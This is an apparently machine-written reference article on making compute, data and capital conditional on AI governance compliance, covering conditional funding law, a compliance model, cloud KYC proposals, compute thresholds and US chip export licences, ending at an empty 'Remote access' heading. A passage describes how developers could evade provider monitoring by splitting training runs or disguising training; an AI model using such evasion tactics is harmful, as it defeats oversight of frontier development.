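# Conditioning access to compute, data and capital on compliance with AI governance requirements

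## What it means to make a resource conditional on compliance

An access condition is a requirement that a person or organisation must meet to obtain or keep a resource. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the resource is usually compute, data or capital. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Data might be medical records or text for training, and capital includes grants, loans and investment. The gatekeeper is the body that holds the resource and decides who receives it, such as a government agency that licenses chip exports, a cloud company that rents out processors, or a pension fund. The recipient is whoever asks for the resource.

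Some schemes of this kind already operate. The United States licenses exports of its most advanced chips, and European public supercomputers give start-ups free computing time on certain terms. Others are still proposals, such as a rule that would require developers to show a cloud company the results of a safety audit before renting very large amounts of compute.

### Conditions and legal duties

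An access condition binds only those who want the resource, and the sanction for breaking it is losing that resource. A general legal duty binds everyone within a legislature's reach and is enforced by fines, injunctions or prosecution. An access condition is weaker in one way, because a developer who needs nothing from the gatekeeper can ignore it, but it can also reach people whom a regulator cannot.

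The textbook example of conditional funding comes from American constitutional law. In 1984 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold a percentage of highway money from any state where people under 21 could lawfully buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, challenged the law. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld it "even if Congress may not regulate drinking ages directly" (*South Dakota v. Dole*, National Constitution Center). The Court said that a condition might be illegitimate if it has nothing to do with the purpose of the money, and that an inducement could be so large that "pressure turns into compulsion", though South Dakota stood to lose only a small share of its funds. Justice O'Connor dissented, writing that Congress may insist that a highway it pays for be safe, but that if the weak connection between highway funding and the drinking age is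 enough, Congress can regulate almost any part of a state's life.

Conditions also work across borders. On 19 November 2026 a rule on remote access to chips took effect, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that use advanced chips subject to US export controls to serve companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such companies with significant compute must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This gives an operator in Malaysia a reason to comply even if it may never face a US court, because it will want the next generation of chips.

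Governments can make resources conditional to reduce AI regulation as well as to promote safety or human rights. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a federal agency to make an estimated $21 billion of broadband funding conditional on states rolling back AI regulations. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, objects that the statute authorizing the funding never mentions AI.

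### The five parts of a scheme

Any access condition has five parts: the resource, the gatekeeper, the standard, the check and the consequence. The standard is what the recipient must do or not do. The check is how the gatekeeper finds out whether the recipient has complied, whether through a form, an identity check, an audit or a usage log. The consequence of failing may be refusal at the outset, suspension later, or repayment of what the recipient has already received.

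In an invented example, a small start-up wants to train a model that reads chest X-rays, and a public agency offers it 40,000 free hours on the graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) in its supercomputer. The hours are the resource and the agency is the gatekeeper. The agency's standard requires the start-up to test the model for errors in each main patient group before release and forbids it from passing its hours to anyone else. The agency checks compliance by reading a testing plan and ownership papers at the application stage, monitoring the usage logs, and sending an auditor once the start-up has used 10,000 hours. The auditor finds that nobody has run the tests. The agency suspends the remaining 30,000 hours until the tests are run, and warns that if the start-up releases the model untested, it will have to repay the market price of the hours it has used. The start-up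 can now run the tests, or leave and rent processors from a commercial cloud.

Real schemes can require much less. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint body for supercomputing, also gives eligible companies free supercomputer time after reviewing their applications, but the general commitments it lists are to acknowledge the resource in publications, contribute to publicity events and submit a final report. Individual calls for applications set further terms. At LUMI, one of the scheme's supercomputers, a small AI company can get approval for up to 50,000 GPU hours in four working days.

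The gatekeeper in such a scheme is often not the body that wrote the standard. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but might have prevented, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes the modern version, in which regulators expect firms to reserve a contractual right to inspect their business partners and to punish those who break the rules. He thinks this could help regulators short of resources, but risks creating "unaccountable authority" if they design it badly.

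Conditions also differ in when they apply. An entry condition applies once, before the recipient gets anything, while a continuing condition applies for as long as the recipient holds the resource, or longer. The grants that the United States gives chip manufacturers under the CHIPS Act of 2022 carry both. A company under the control of China or another "foreign country of concern" cannot receive a grant. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the programme, sets out the continuing obligations of companies that do receive one in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). For ten years from the award, a recipient may not make significant deals to expand chip-making capacity in such a country, with some exceptions. It must notify the Commerce Secretary before any such deal, even one that it believes an exception allows. A breach can cost the company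 the full grant.

Some conditions offer a reward and others threaten an exclusion. The start-up's free hours are a reward, something it would otherwise lack. An export licence requirement threatens exclusion, because a buyer without a licence can't get chips it could otherwise have bought. Lawyers disagree about how much this difference matters. *Conditional Spending*, an encyclopedia article on American constitutional law, describes one view, that the recipient of an offer can refuse it and carry on as before, while someone facing a fine has no choice. Early Supreme Court cases held instead that withholding a benefit and imposing a fine are conceptually the same. Much seems to depend on what else the recipient can get. A start-up that can use a commercial cloud instead can realistically refuse the agency's terms, but a company with no other source of chips can hardly refuse.

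### When compliance pays

This reference uses its own deliberately simple model of how much a gatekeeper can get a recipient to do. Let V be the value of the resource to the recipient, S the value of the best substitute, c the cost of complying, and p the chance that the gatekeeper catches and punishes a breach. A punished recipient loses the resource and falls back on the substitute.

A recipient that complies gets V − c. One that takes the resource and breaks the condition can expect (1 − p)V + pS, which equals V − p(V − S).

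Compliance therefore pays when V − c ≥ V − p(V − S), or, after rearranging, when **c ≤ p(V − S)**.

Suppose the resource is worth $100 million, a substitute is worth $60 million, and the gatekeeper catches one breach in four. The recipient will spend up to $10 million on compliance, a quarter of the $40 million it would lose by having to use the substitute. If the gatekeeper catches half of all breaches, that limit rises to $20 million. If it still catches one in four but a rival supplier raises the substitute's value to $90 million, the limit falls to $2.5 million, and the gatekeeper would have to catch every breach to bring it back to $10 million.

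The model also predicts that, above the threshold, recipients will sign up and cheat rather than walk away. With the first set of numbers and a compliance cost of $15 million, a recipient gets $60 million from the substitute, $85 million from complying and an expected $90 million from cheating.

Late detection and mistaken cutoffs lower the threshold further. A gatekeeper that discovers the breach after the recipient has drawn half the value can take away only the other half, so the threshold falls from $10 million to $5 million. Repayment clauses can make up the difference. If a gatekeeper mistakenly cuts off compliant recipients with probability q, complying reduces the risk of losing access only from p to q, and the condition becomes c ≤ (p − q)(V − S). An error rate of 5% lowers the original $10 million to $8 million. The model leaves out reputation, conscience and criminal penalties,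 any of which would make people comply more readily than these figures suggest.

### Why compute attracts the idea

Many of the AI proposals concern compute. Later work usually cites the version of the argument for focusing on compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which gives four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

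Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and the buildings that house such machines can cover several football fields. It is excludable because anyone who wants to use a chip must own or rent it, and whoever possesses it can disconnect everyone else. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Few firms supply it. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML built, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

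Ownership of finished chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply, and rated no other input high on any of these. They rated data low on detectability and concentration of supply and medium on the other two. Algorithms were low on detectability and excludability and medium on the rest. Talent (the skilled people who build the systems) was low on quantifiability and medium on the rest.

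*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that a developer planning a large deployment on rented machines first submit audit results. The cloud company could then restrict access at any time if it detected a possible violation. Regulators would set the terms and the company would only carry them out, because it earns money by approving customers. Continuing conditions suit renting better than selling, since a seller loses control of a chip once it ships, whereas a cloud company can adjust or stop its service. This is partly why the paper recommends working through cloud companies over blunt export controls.

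Data lacks this advantage because of what Sastry and colleagues, borrowing a phrase, call the "copy problem". Once a recipient has downloaded a dataset, it can keep and share copies at almost no cost, whatever the custodian later decides. In the model's terms, the copy is a perfect substitute, so S equals V and threatening to withdraw access gives the custodian no leverage. To keep access conditional, a custodian has to let people work on the data without giving them a copy.

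Capital can run out, but it is fungible, so a grant that a company may spend only on safety research can free the same sum of its own money for whatever the funder meant to prevent. The CHIPS rule addresses this by binding the corporate group as well as the funded project. NIST explains that a recipient can lose its whole grant if an affiliate carries out a forbidden factory expansion or a company under common control does certain joint research. Capital also has many holders, so a developer that dislikes one investor's terms can try another. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds with trillions of dollars of exposure to frontier AI.

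The case for making access to compute conditional rests on facts about the industry that may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 10²⁵ in two years, which still requires a large data centre. At the fast end, it would take under 3 × 10²², which a modest cluster could handle. Developers can also avoid most of the training by adapting an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a developer can get more out of a finished model by spending more compute each time it runs. Sastry and colleagues anticipated part of this and answered that the most capable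 models of any given year will still need enormous clusters, so conditions on compute can govern the frontier even as they stop reaching less capable models. That answer is reasonable if the danger lies in being first to reach a capability, but it does little about the danger from a fixed level of capability that more people can afford every year.

### The camps and what divides them

Safety researchers want compute suppliers to screen customers with know-your-customer checks on who is renting and for what purpose. National-security officials want to deny computing power to rival states. The November rule is meant to stop remote rental from undoing the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Human-rights advocates want cloud companies and investors to use their commercial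 leverage over customers who cause harm, through a six-step due diligence process. Supporters of conditions on public resources argue that whoever takes public money or compute owes the public something in return. Economic critics reply that requiring permission slows innovation and that large firms can bear the paperwork most easily. Civil-liberties critics fear the power that any of these schemes would give governments and suppliers.

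Most of their disagreements are about quantities in the model. They disagree about whether gatekeepers can tell good recipients from bad ones, so that p is high and q is low, and whether recipients spend c on safer conduct or on better documents. They also disagree about how close S comes to V, now that chips move through third countries and capable models are free to download, and how c compares between small and large companies.

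The model has no term for the remaining question of who decides. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the argument from compute's four properties "cuts two ways," because a cloud provider that can enforce a state's export controls could use the same monitoring and graduated sanctions for a community that governs its own shared machines.

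## Cloud and compute providers as checkpoints for advanced AI

Regulators who want to supervise frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, mostly depend on what developers report about themselves. Companies that rent out chips bill by the hour, so they have their own records of how many chips each customer used and for how long. They can also cut a customer off. Under proposals to use these companies as checkpoints, a regulator could compare a developer's reports with the provider's records and have a training run stopped before it finished. Liability law, by contrast, usually applies only after harm has occurred, a "timing gap" that *From Compute to Coercion*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes for AI-enabled influence and cyber operations. Few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so the checks could leave nearly all other customers unaffected.

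### The know-your-customer scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a detailed proposal for the US government to use compute providers as checkpoints for advanced AI. The scheme borrows the know-your-customer (KYC) check from banking.

The scheme starts with a threshold for the size of a training run, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. They reasoned that anyone who can spend that much can afford the paperwork. The provider would count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without having passed the check would lose access. Most would pass the check much earlier, because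 an order for thousands of chips already goes through a sales team.

For this check, the customer gives the provider proof of incorporation and the names of its directors, senior managers and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership. The provider checks this information against government registers, and asks what the computing power is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it.

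The provider then keeps records of whom it served and whom it refused, and watches for changes in usage. If a customer said it would only run a finished model but its usage looks like training, the provider should ask why.

The provider must report some customers. Egan and Heim's possible warning signs include a place on the US Entity List (foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply), funding from an unclear source, and directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern. Another is a request for much more compute than today's leading models need. This last sign would also flag an honest laboratory preparing its next big model, which seems partly intended, since the scheme is also meant to warn the government of sudden jumps in capability.

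Finally, the government could order a provider to pause or end service to any customer that violates the scheme. It would also fine providers that deliberately ignore their duties, as banks did until regulators began to penalise them.

The measures described so far don't include checking whether a model is safe, which Egan and Heim leave to a later stage. If the government made AI companies' voluntary commitments on safe development and cybersecurity mandatory, a provider could ask for confirmation that a customer was meeting them before providing the compute.

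### Who crosses a threshold of 10²⁶

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of their maximum speed, each chip performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 32,500 chips for 90 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million.

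The table applies the same assumptions to some invented customers, including the X-ray start-up from the previous section.

| Customer | Chips and time | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray start-up | 40,000 chip-hours in all | 5.7 × 10²² | 0.06% |
| Small model developer | 1,000 chips for 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Large model developer | 10,000 chips for 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 31% |
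| The same developer on a longer lease | 10,000 chips for a year | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 125% |
| Frontier developer | 100,000 chips for 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 308% |

The large developer would still be under the American threshold after a quarter but would cross it if it kept going for a year, so a provider has to track the running total as well as the size of the order. The developer would cross the European threshold within the first quarter. A customer with 32,500 chips would trigger the 50% warning on day 45 and the 80% warning on day 72.

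In practice, the provider has to estimate a customer's compute from the hours billed by assuming a rate of use. A cautious provider that assumed full speed would worry about anyone who rented 13,000 chips for 90 days. The bill also covers more than the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that experiments and refinements can bring the total to between two and four times the compute of that run, so a customer that has rented 10²⁶ operations may have trained a model with only a quarter to a half of that. They expect few customers to be close enough to the threshold for this to matter, since most will use far less or far more.

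### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Egan and Heim developed the idea with six colleagues in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which gives compute providers four roles. As securers, they protect models from theft. As record keepers, they store information on who used what. As verifiers, they compare a customer's description of its work with the usage they observe. This could expose a developer that claims to be training several small models, each below a reporting threshold, but is using all the machines to train one large model. As enforcers, they can slow a suspicious job or reduce the customer's allocation during an investigation, or close the account.

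How well a provider could verify anything depends on what data it has. It already has customers' names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses they log in from, though customers can fake much of this. It also has billing records of the chips and hours each customer uses, which customers can hardly alter. Providers usually measure power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some also record how hard each chip is working. Six commercial providers told researchers that they often used such measurements to understand customers' workloads and optimise their services.

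Such measurements can often distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). In one set of experiments on more than 3,000 jobs, software distinguished between kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. According to the paper, real data centres are messier than these tests, and even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

A provider normally can't see a customer's code or data, so it can't tell which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Researchers are working on ways to prove such things without exposing the rest of the code or data. For now, a provider enforcing a safety condition would have to rely on a document that someone else had issued, such as a licence or an audit report. Its own measurements could show that a customer needed a licence, but not whether the customer met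 the requirements for one.

### The American proposal of 2024

The United States came closest to putting customer checks for cloud computing into law. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud infrastructure, because foreign hackers were renting servers and moving on before anyone could trace them. President Biden's order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two requirements in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*.

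The identity checks would have applied to every foreign customer, however small. Before opening an account, a provider would have had to collect names, addresses, means of payment and the identities of beneficial owners. It would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Customers whose owners were all American would have been exempt once the provider had verified this.

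A separate duty in the proposed rule gave providers 15 days to report any transaction that they knew could result in a foreign person training a large model that might aid cyberattacks. The proposed text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, uses the export-control regulations' definition of "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability. The duty also covered American companies that invest in foreign developers by giving them computing credits. Each report had to include an estimate of the number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, the customer's methods of protecting its model, and any serious breach in the last four years. The department left the technical definition of a large model to later notices.

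This scheme was meant to find out who was training what, and it set no safety standard for customers to meet. The Commerce Secretary could restrict accounts only over malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply with an order to restrict an account, so the 90-day training run in the example would have finished long before the deadline.

In an earlier round of comments, some respondents told the department that serious hackers would evade identity checks, and others said that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud providers. Most respondents expected substantial costs.

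The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks were based on the separate 2021 order. AGORA listed the proposal as neither enacted nor finalised, based on a text collected in March 2025. No final rule or formal withdrawal appears to have followed by December 2026.

### Identity checks and safety conditions

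No jurisdiction appears to make access to rented compute depend on compliance with safety rules. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, states in an undated explainer that no customer-check scheme for AI exists. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is in force, but it places duties on model developers and doesn't require cloud companies to turn away those who neglect them. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 restricts access based on the amount of compute and the country where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, so it treats careful and careless Chinese laboratories the same.

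There are many proposals for safety conditions, then, but none has been implemented. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that compute providers refuse service to unlicensed firms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require providers to deny frontier-scale compute to anyone a regulator had not verified and approved, and inspectors would check the providers' logs for compliance. Both proposals need a body that can decide which developers are safe enough, and identity checks don't provide one.

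### Developers who own their data centres

A checkpoint at a cloud provider doesn't affect developers that don't rent compute. Several of the largest AI developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centres, and others have close financial ties to their suppliers.

*Governing Through the Cloud* counts anyone who operates large AI data centres as a compute provider, including a company that uses them only for itself. Google's data-centre business would then keep records on Google's AI developers. The paper acknowledges that the two would have a strong incentive to collude, and proposes inspections, a whistleblower scheme and operating licences. Egan and Heim had already noted that covering in-house computing would probably require a new executive order.

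These remedies might work, but they give up much of the appeal of using providers as checkpoints. The provider's records were valuable because they came from a third party, and a regulator that has to inspect the developer's own buildings is regulating the developer directly. The threat of a cutoff also weakens, since nobody can withdraw chips that a company already owns. A government can still withhold the next generation of chips, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a safety regime.

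Executive Order 14110 sought to identify large computing clusters by requiring owners to report any capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed. The 32,500 chips in the example would have reached only a third of that threshold, yet could have trained a model using 10²⁶ operations in three months.

### Work split between providers

A developer can also divide a training run among several cloud companies, each of which sees only a part below the threshold. This resembles "structuring" in banking, where people break up a large payment to avoid having it reported.

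*Governing Through the Cloud* replies that a significantly better model usually needs about ten times the compute of the last one. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to split the next one across more than ten providers, and there may not be ten with enough chips. This is a good answer for a run of 10²⁷ operations, but a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ could stay under the threshold with only two providers.

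A developer might instead train for 45 days with one provider and then move the half-finished model to another. Each provider would record 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the threshold. To catch this, the paper recommends that providers also monitor the rate of use, because both would see a customer using compute fast enough to cross the threshold in 90 days.

Splitting a training run among providers has become easier since then. Training normally requires chips to exchange results constantly, which favours a single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It concludes that splitting a run is "significantly more feasible than before", but says it is unclear how likely anyone is to try. Providers could look for the traffic that a split run would create between them,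 but only if they share information, which American competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim asked for official guidance on such sharing.

Defenders such as Seferis and Fist (2025) reply that splitting is still detectable. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which reports their argument, adds that it works only if each provider can recognise training on its own machines, so a customer can defeat it by disguising training as something else. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that nobody had systematically tested the classification software against customers who were trying to fool it. However, disguise usually makes training less efficient, and on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars the waste could be a deterrent. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, would rely less on cloud companies'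 ability to recognise training. He recommends registering every cluster above a certain speed or memory size, along with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection.

### Thresholds that age

A fixed threshold catches more models every year as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 81 models above 10²⁶ operations and 165 above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. A regulator that wanted to deal only with a handful of leading developers would have to keep raising the threshold. But developers also learn to get the same capability from less compute, so a regulator worried about a particular dangerous capability would have to keep lowering it. Egan and Heim propose that government and industry review the threshold regularly and raise or lower it as needed. That is sensible, but the regulator would still have to choose between the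 two aims.

Inference makes the choice harder, because a finished model can also give better answers when it uses more compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more compute during inference. The model would still fall below both the American and the European thresholds, which count only training compute.

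One possible fix is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training prepares them to benefit from long computation. On the earlier assumptions, 325 H100s would reach that threshold in 90 days for about $1.4 million. Providers would have to check many more customers, including small companies and some universities. They would also need to know how a customer had trained its model, which billing records don't show.

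The alternative is to monitor inference. Providers can measure the compute a customer uses to run models as easily as the compute it uses to train them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers looking for unusual surges, such as from someone using AI to find security holes in software, but doubts that misuse will need enough compute to stand out from ordinary business use.

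### Customer privacy

Cloud customers pay partly for confidentiality, and some providers sell services designed to keep even the provider from seeing what customers run. Proponents of provider checks respond that the checks need only usage totals and traffic patterns, most of which providers already collect. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that European data protection law protects individuals much more than companies, and that nearly all the customers affected are large companies.

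That argument is persuasive for chip-hours but much less so for identity records. Egan and Heim suggest collecting information that includes the home addresses, birth dates and nationalities of owners and key staff, which is personal data whatever the size of the company. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* reports that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, judged KYC for cloud providers incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy. Checking only customers above a high threshold would greatly reduce the conflict, which is another reason to be wary of lowering the threshold. The 2024 proposal had no such threshold and included checks on every foreign account.

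Foreign customers also worry that their provider's government will read the information the provider collects about them. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that US authorities used surveillance powers in 2022 to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. For allied countries, it suggests that the provider report to the customer's own government, which would pass on an agreed part of the information, so a French developer renting from an American company would be accountable to the French government.

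## Export licences that attach conditions to advanced chips

Export licensing is the most developed condition on access to compute now in force. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has decided who outside the United States may receive the most advanced AI chips, and it has revised the terms several times.

### Compute as a strategic good

Supporters of chip controls see advanced compute as a strategic good, like missile parts, and think a government should allow its export only when that serves national security. On this view, no foreign buyer is entitled to it. Even American sellers have only "export privileges", as the regulations call them, which BIS can take away.

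An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have Congress state that AI is transforming "military affairs and the balance of power" and that protecting America's lead in semiconductors is essential to national security. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, reports that the agency concluded in 2022 that certain foreign armed forces and intelligence services would use advanced AI to speed up planning and logistics, improve autonomous systems for jamming and radar, and monitor citizens. BIS restricted chip exports to prevent this.

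Safety researchers worry about developers that fail to test their models, but a defence official may think it worse for a rival's army to have a model that has been thoroughly tested and works reliably.

Supporters of the national-security position also disagree about how many chips to sell abroad. The Diffusion Rule acknowledged that the world would miss some of the benefits of AI unless trusted foreign companies could buy large quantities of chips. A year later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the limits on chips for China, also justifying the change by the need to maintain American leadership in AI.

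### How a licence works

Suppose that an invented Malaysian company wants 5,000 Nvidia H100s for a data centre in Johor.

The exporter first classifies the product. Advanced chips come under number 3A090 on the government's control list, and computers that contain them come under 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast, which gives nearly the same TPP. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the main controlled category, according to the National Law Review.

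The rules also depend on the destination and are strictest for Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. Malaysia isn't in that group, and in practice a shipment there needed no licence on grounds of destination until November 2026.

The exporter has to find out who the buyer is and whether it is on the Entity List. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). BIS would therefore treat a company in Johor as Chinese if a Shanghai group owned it.

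An end-use control adds a licence requirement because of what the buyer will do with the product, such as designing weapons. It normally applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of that use. As in the 2024 cloud proposal, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable. BIS can also infer knowledge if the exporter deliberately avoided the facts.

If the sale needs a licence, BIS and other departments review the application under a stated policy. They either apply a presumption of denial, refusing unless the applicant makes an unusually good case, or review case by case, weighing the facts of each sale. An approval can carry conditions on who may use the chips or what the recipient must report. Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), a legal note on a Chinese business site, lists the penalties for a breach as a civil fine of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the deal, whichever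 is higher, and up to 20 years in prison for criminal violations.

### Validated end users

Licensing every shipment separately is slow for a data centre that buys thousands of chips a year. In October 2024 BIS extended its "validated end user" scheme, which already covered other goods, to data centres. Officials from several departments vet the recipient in advance. Applicants disclose their customers, describe their physical and digital security, and agree to inspections. Exporters can then supply an approved data centre without applying for a licence each time.

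The scheme rewards companies for accepting scrutiny. It was useful only in countries that exporters needed a licence to ship to, such as the Gulf states, so the Malaysian company would have had no reason to apply in 2024.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. It also covered the unpublished weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) of the most advanced models. BIS planned to judge each application on the destination, the quantity, and the security measures the recipient agreed to.

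Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries, with close allies in the first, Macau and the D:5 countries in the third, and everyone else in the second. Each second-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP, roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which it could double by making commitments to the US government. An exception covered small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, according to a government notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. The Malaysian company's 5,000 chips come to 79 million TPP, about three times the small-order limit and a tenth of Malaysia's quota.

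A company could avoid the country quota by becoming a universal or national validated end user. Universal status was open only to companies headquartered in allied countries and let them build data centres in much of the world. National status was open to companies from almost anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, and gave them their own allocation in each host country.

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists demanding security requirements, including FedRAMP High (the US government's cloud-security standard for its most sensitive unclassified data), AI-specific cybersecurity, checks on staff and suppliers, and "ownership security". If different companies owned the building, the chips and the software controls, the owner of the chips had to apply and might need written assurances from the others. According to another notice, *NEW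 BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, reviewers would also look at an applicant's ties to governments and armed forces in Macau and the D:5 countries, including direct sales and contracts.

Universal validated end users also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one, according to the regulation as reproduced by CustomsMobile. They could keep no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside allied countries, however good their security was. BIS reasoned that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when a validated company operates in an allied country with good export controls, and that the risk may be greatest for the largest models.

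No company ever had to comply with the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to prepare, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It was formally repealed in November 2026. The rule is therefore a useful draft of what a demanding licence might contain, but it provides no evidence of whether recipients would have met the security standard or what that would have cost them.

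### Chips for China

On 15 January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing power and faster memory, is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

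Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert factory capacity from chips for the American market. Total exports of a given chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped of that chip to American customers, measured in total processing performance (TPP). If a company has shipped 600,000 units of a chip to American customers, it can send up to 300,000 to China and Macau combined.

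The recipient must also describe its physical security and its procedures for keeping out remote users who work for armed forces, intelligence services or weapons programmes, or who are on the Entity List. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the recipient won't pass model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. The exporter must also verify that barred users won't get remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

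These last two conditions extend the licence beyond the chip to what someone makes with it. They would be hard to check, since a model is a file that can be copied without anything going missing from the data centre. BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate".

An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment before it leaves. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason. The laboratory measures the chips' processing power and memory to check that they are no better than the exporter claims, but it doesn't test any AI system.

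The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, even though American officials could probably inspect a site there more easily than one in China.

### Remote access

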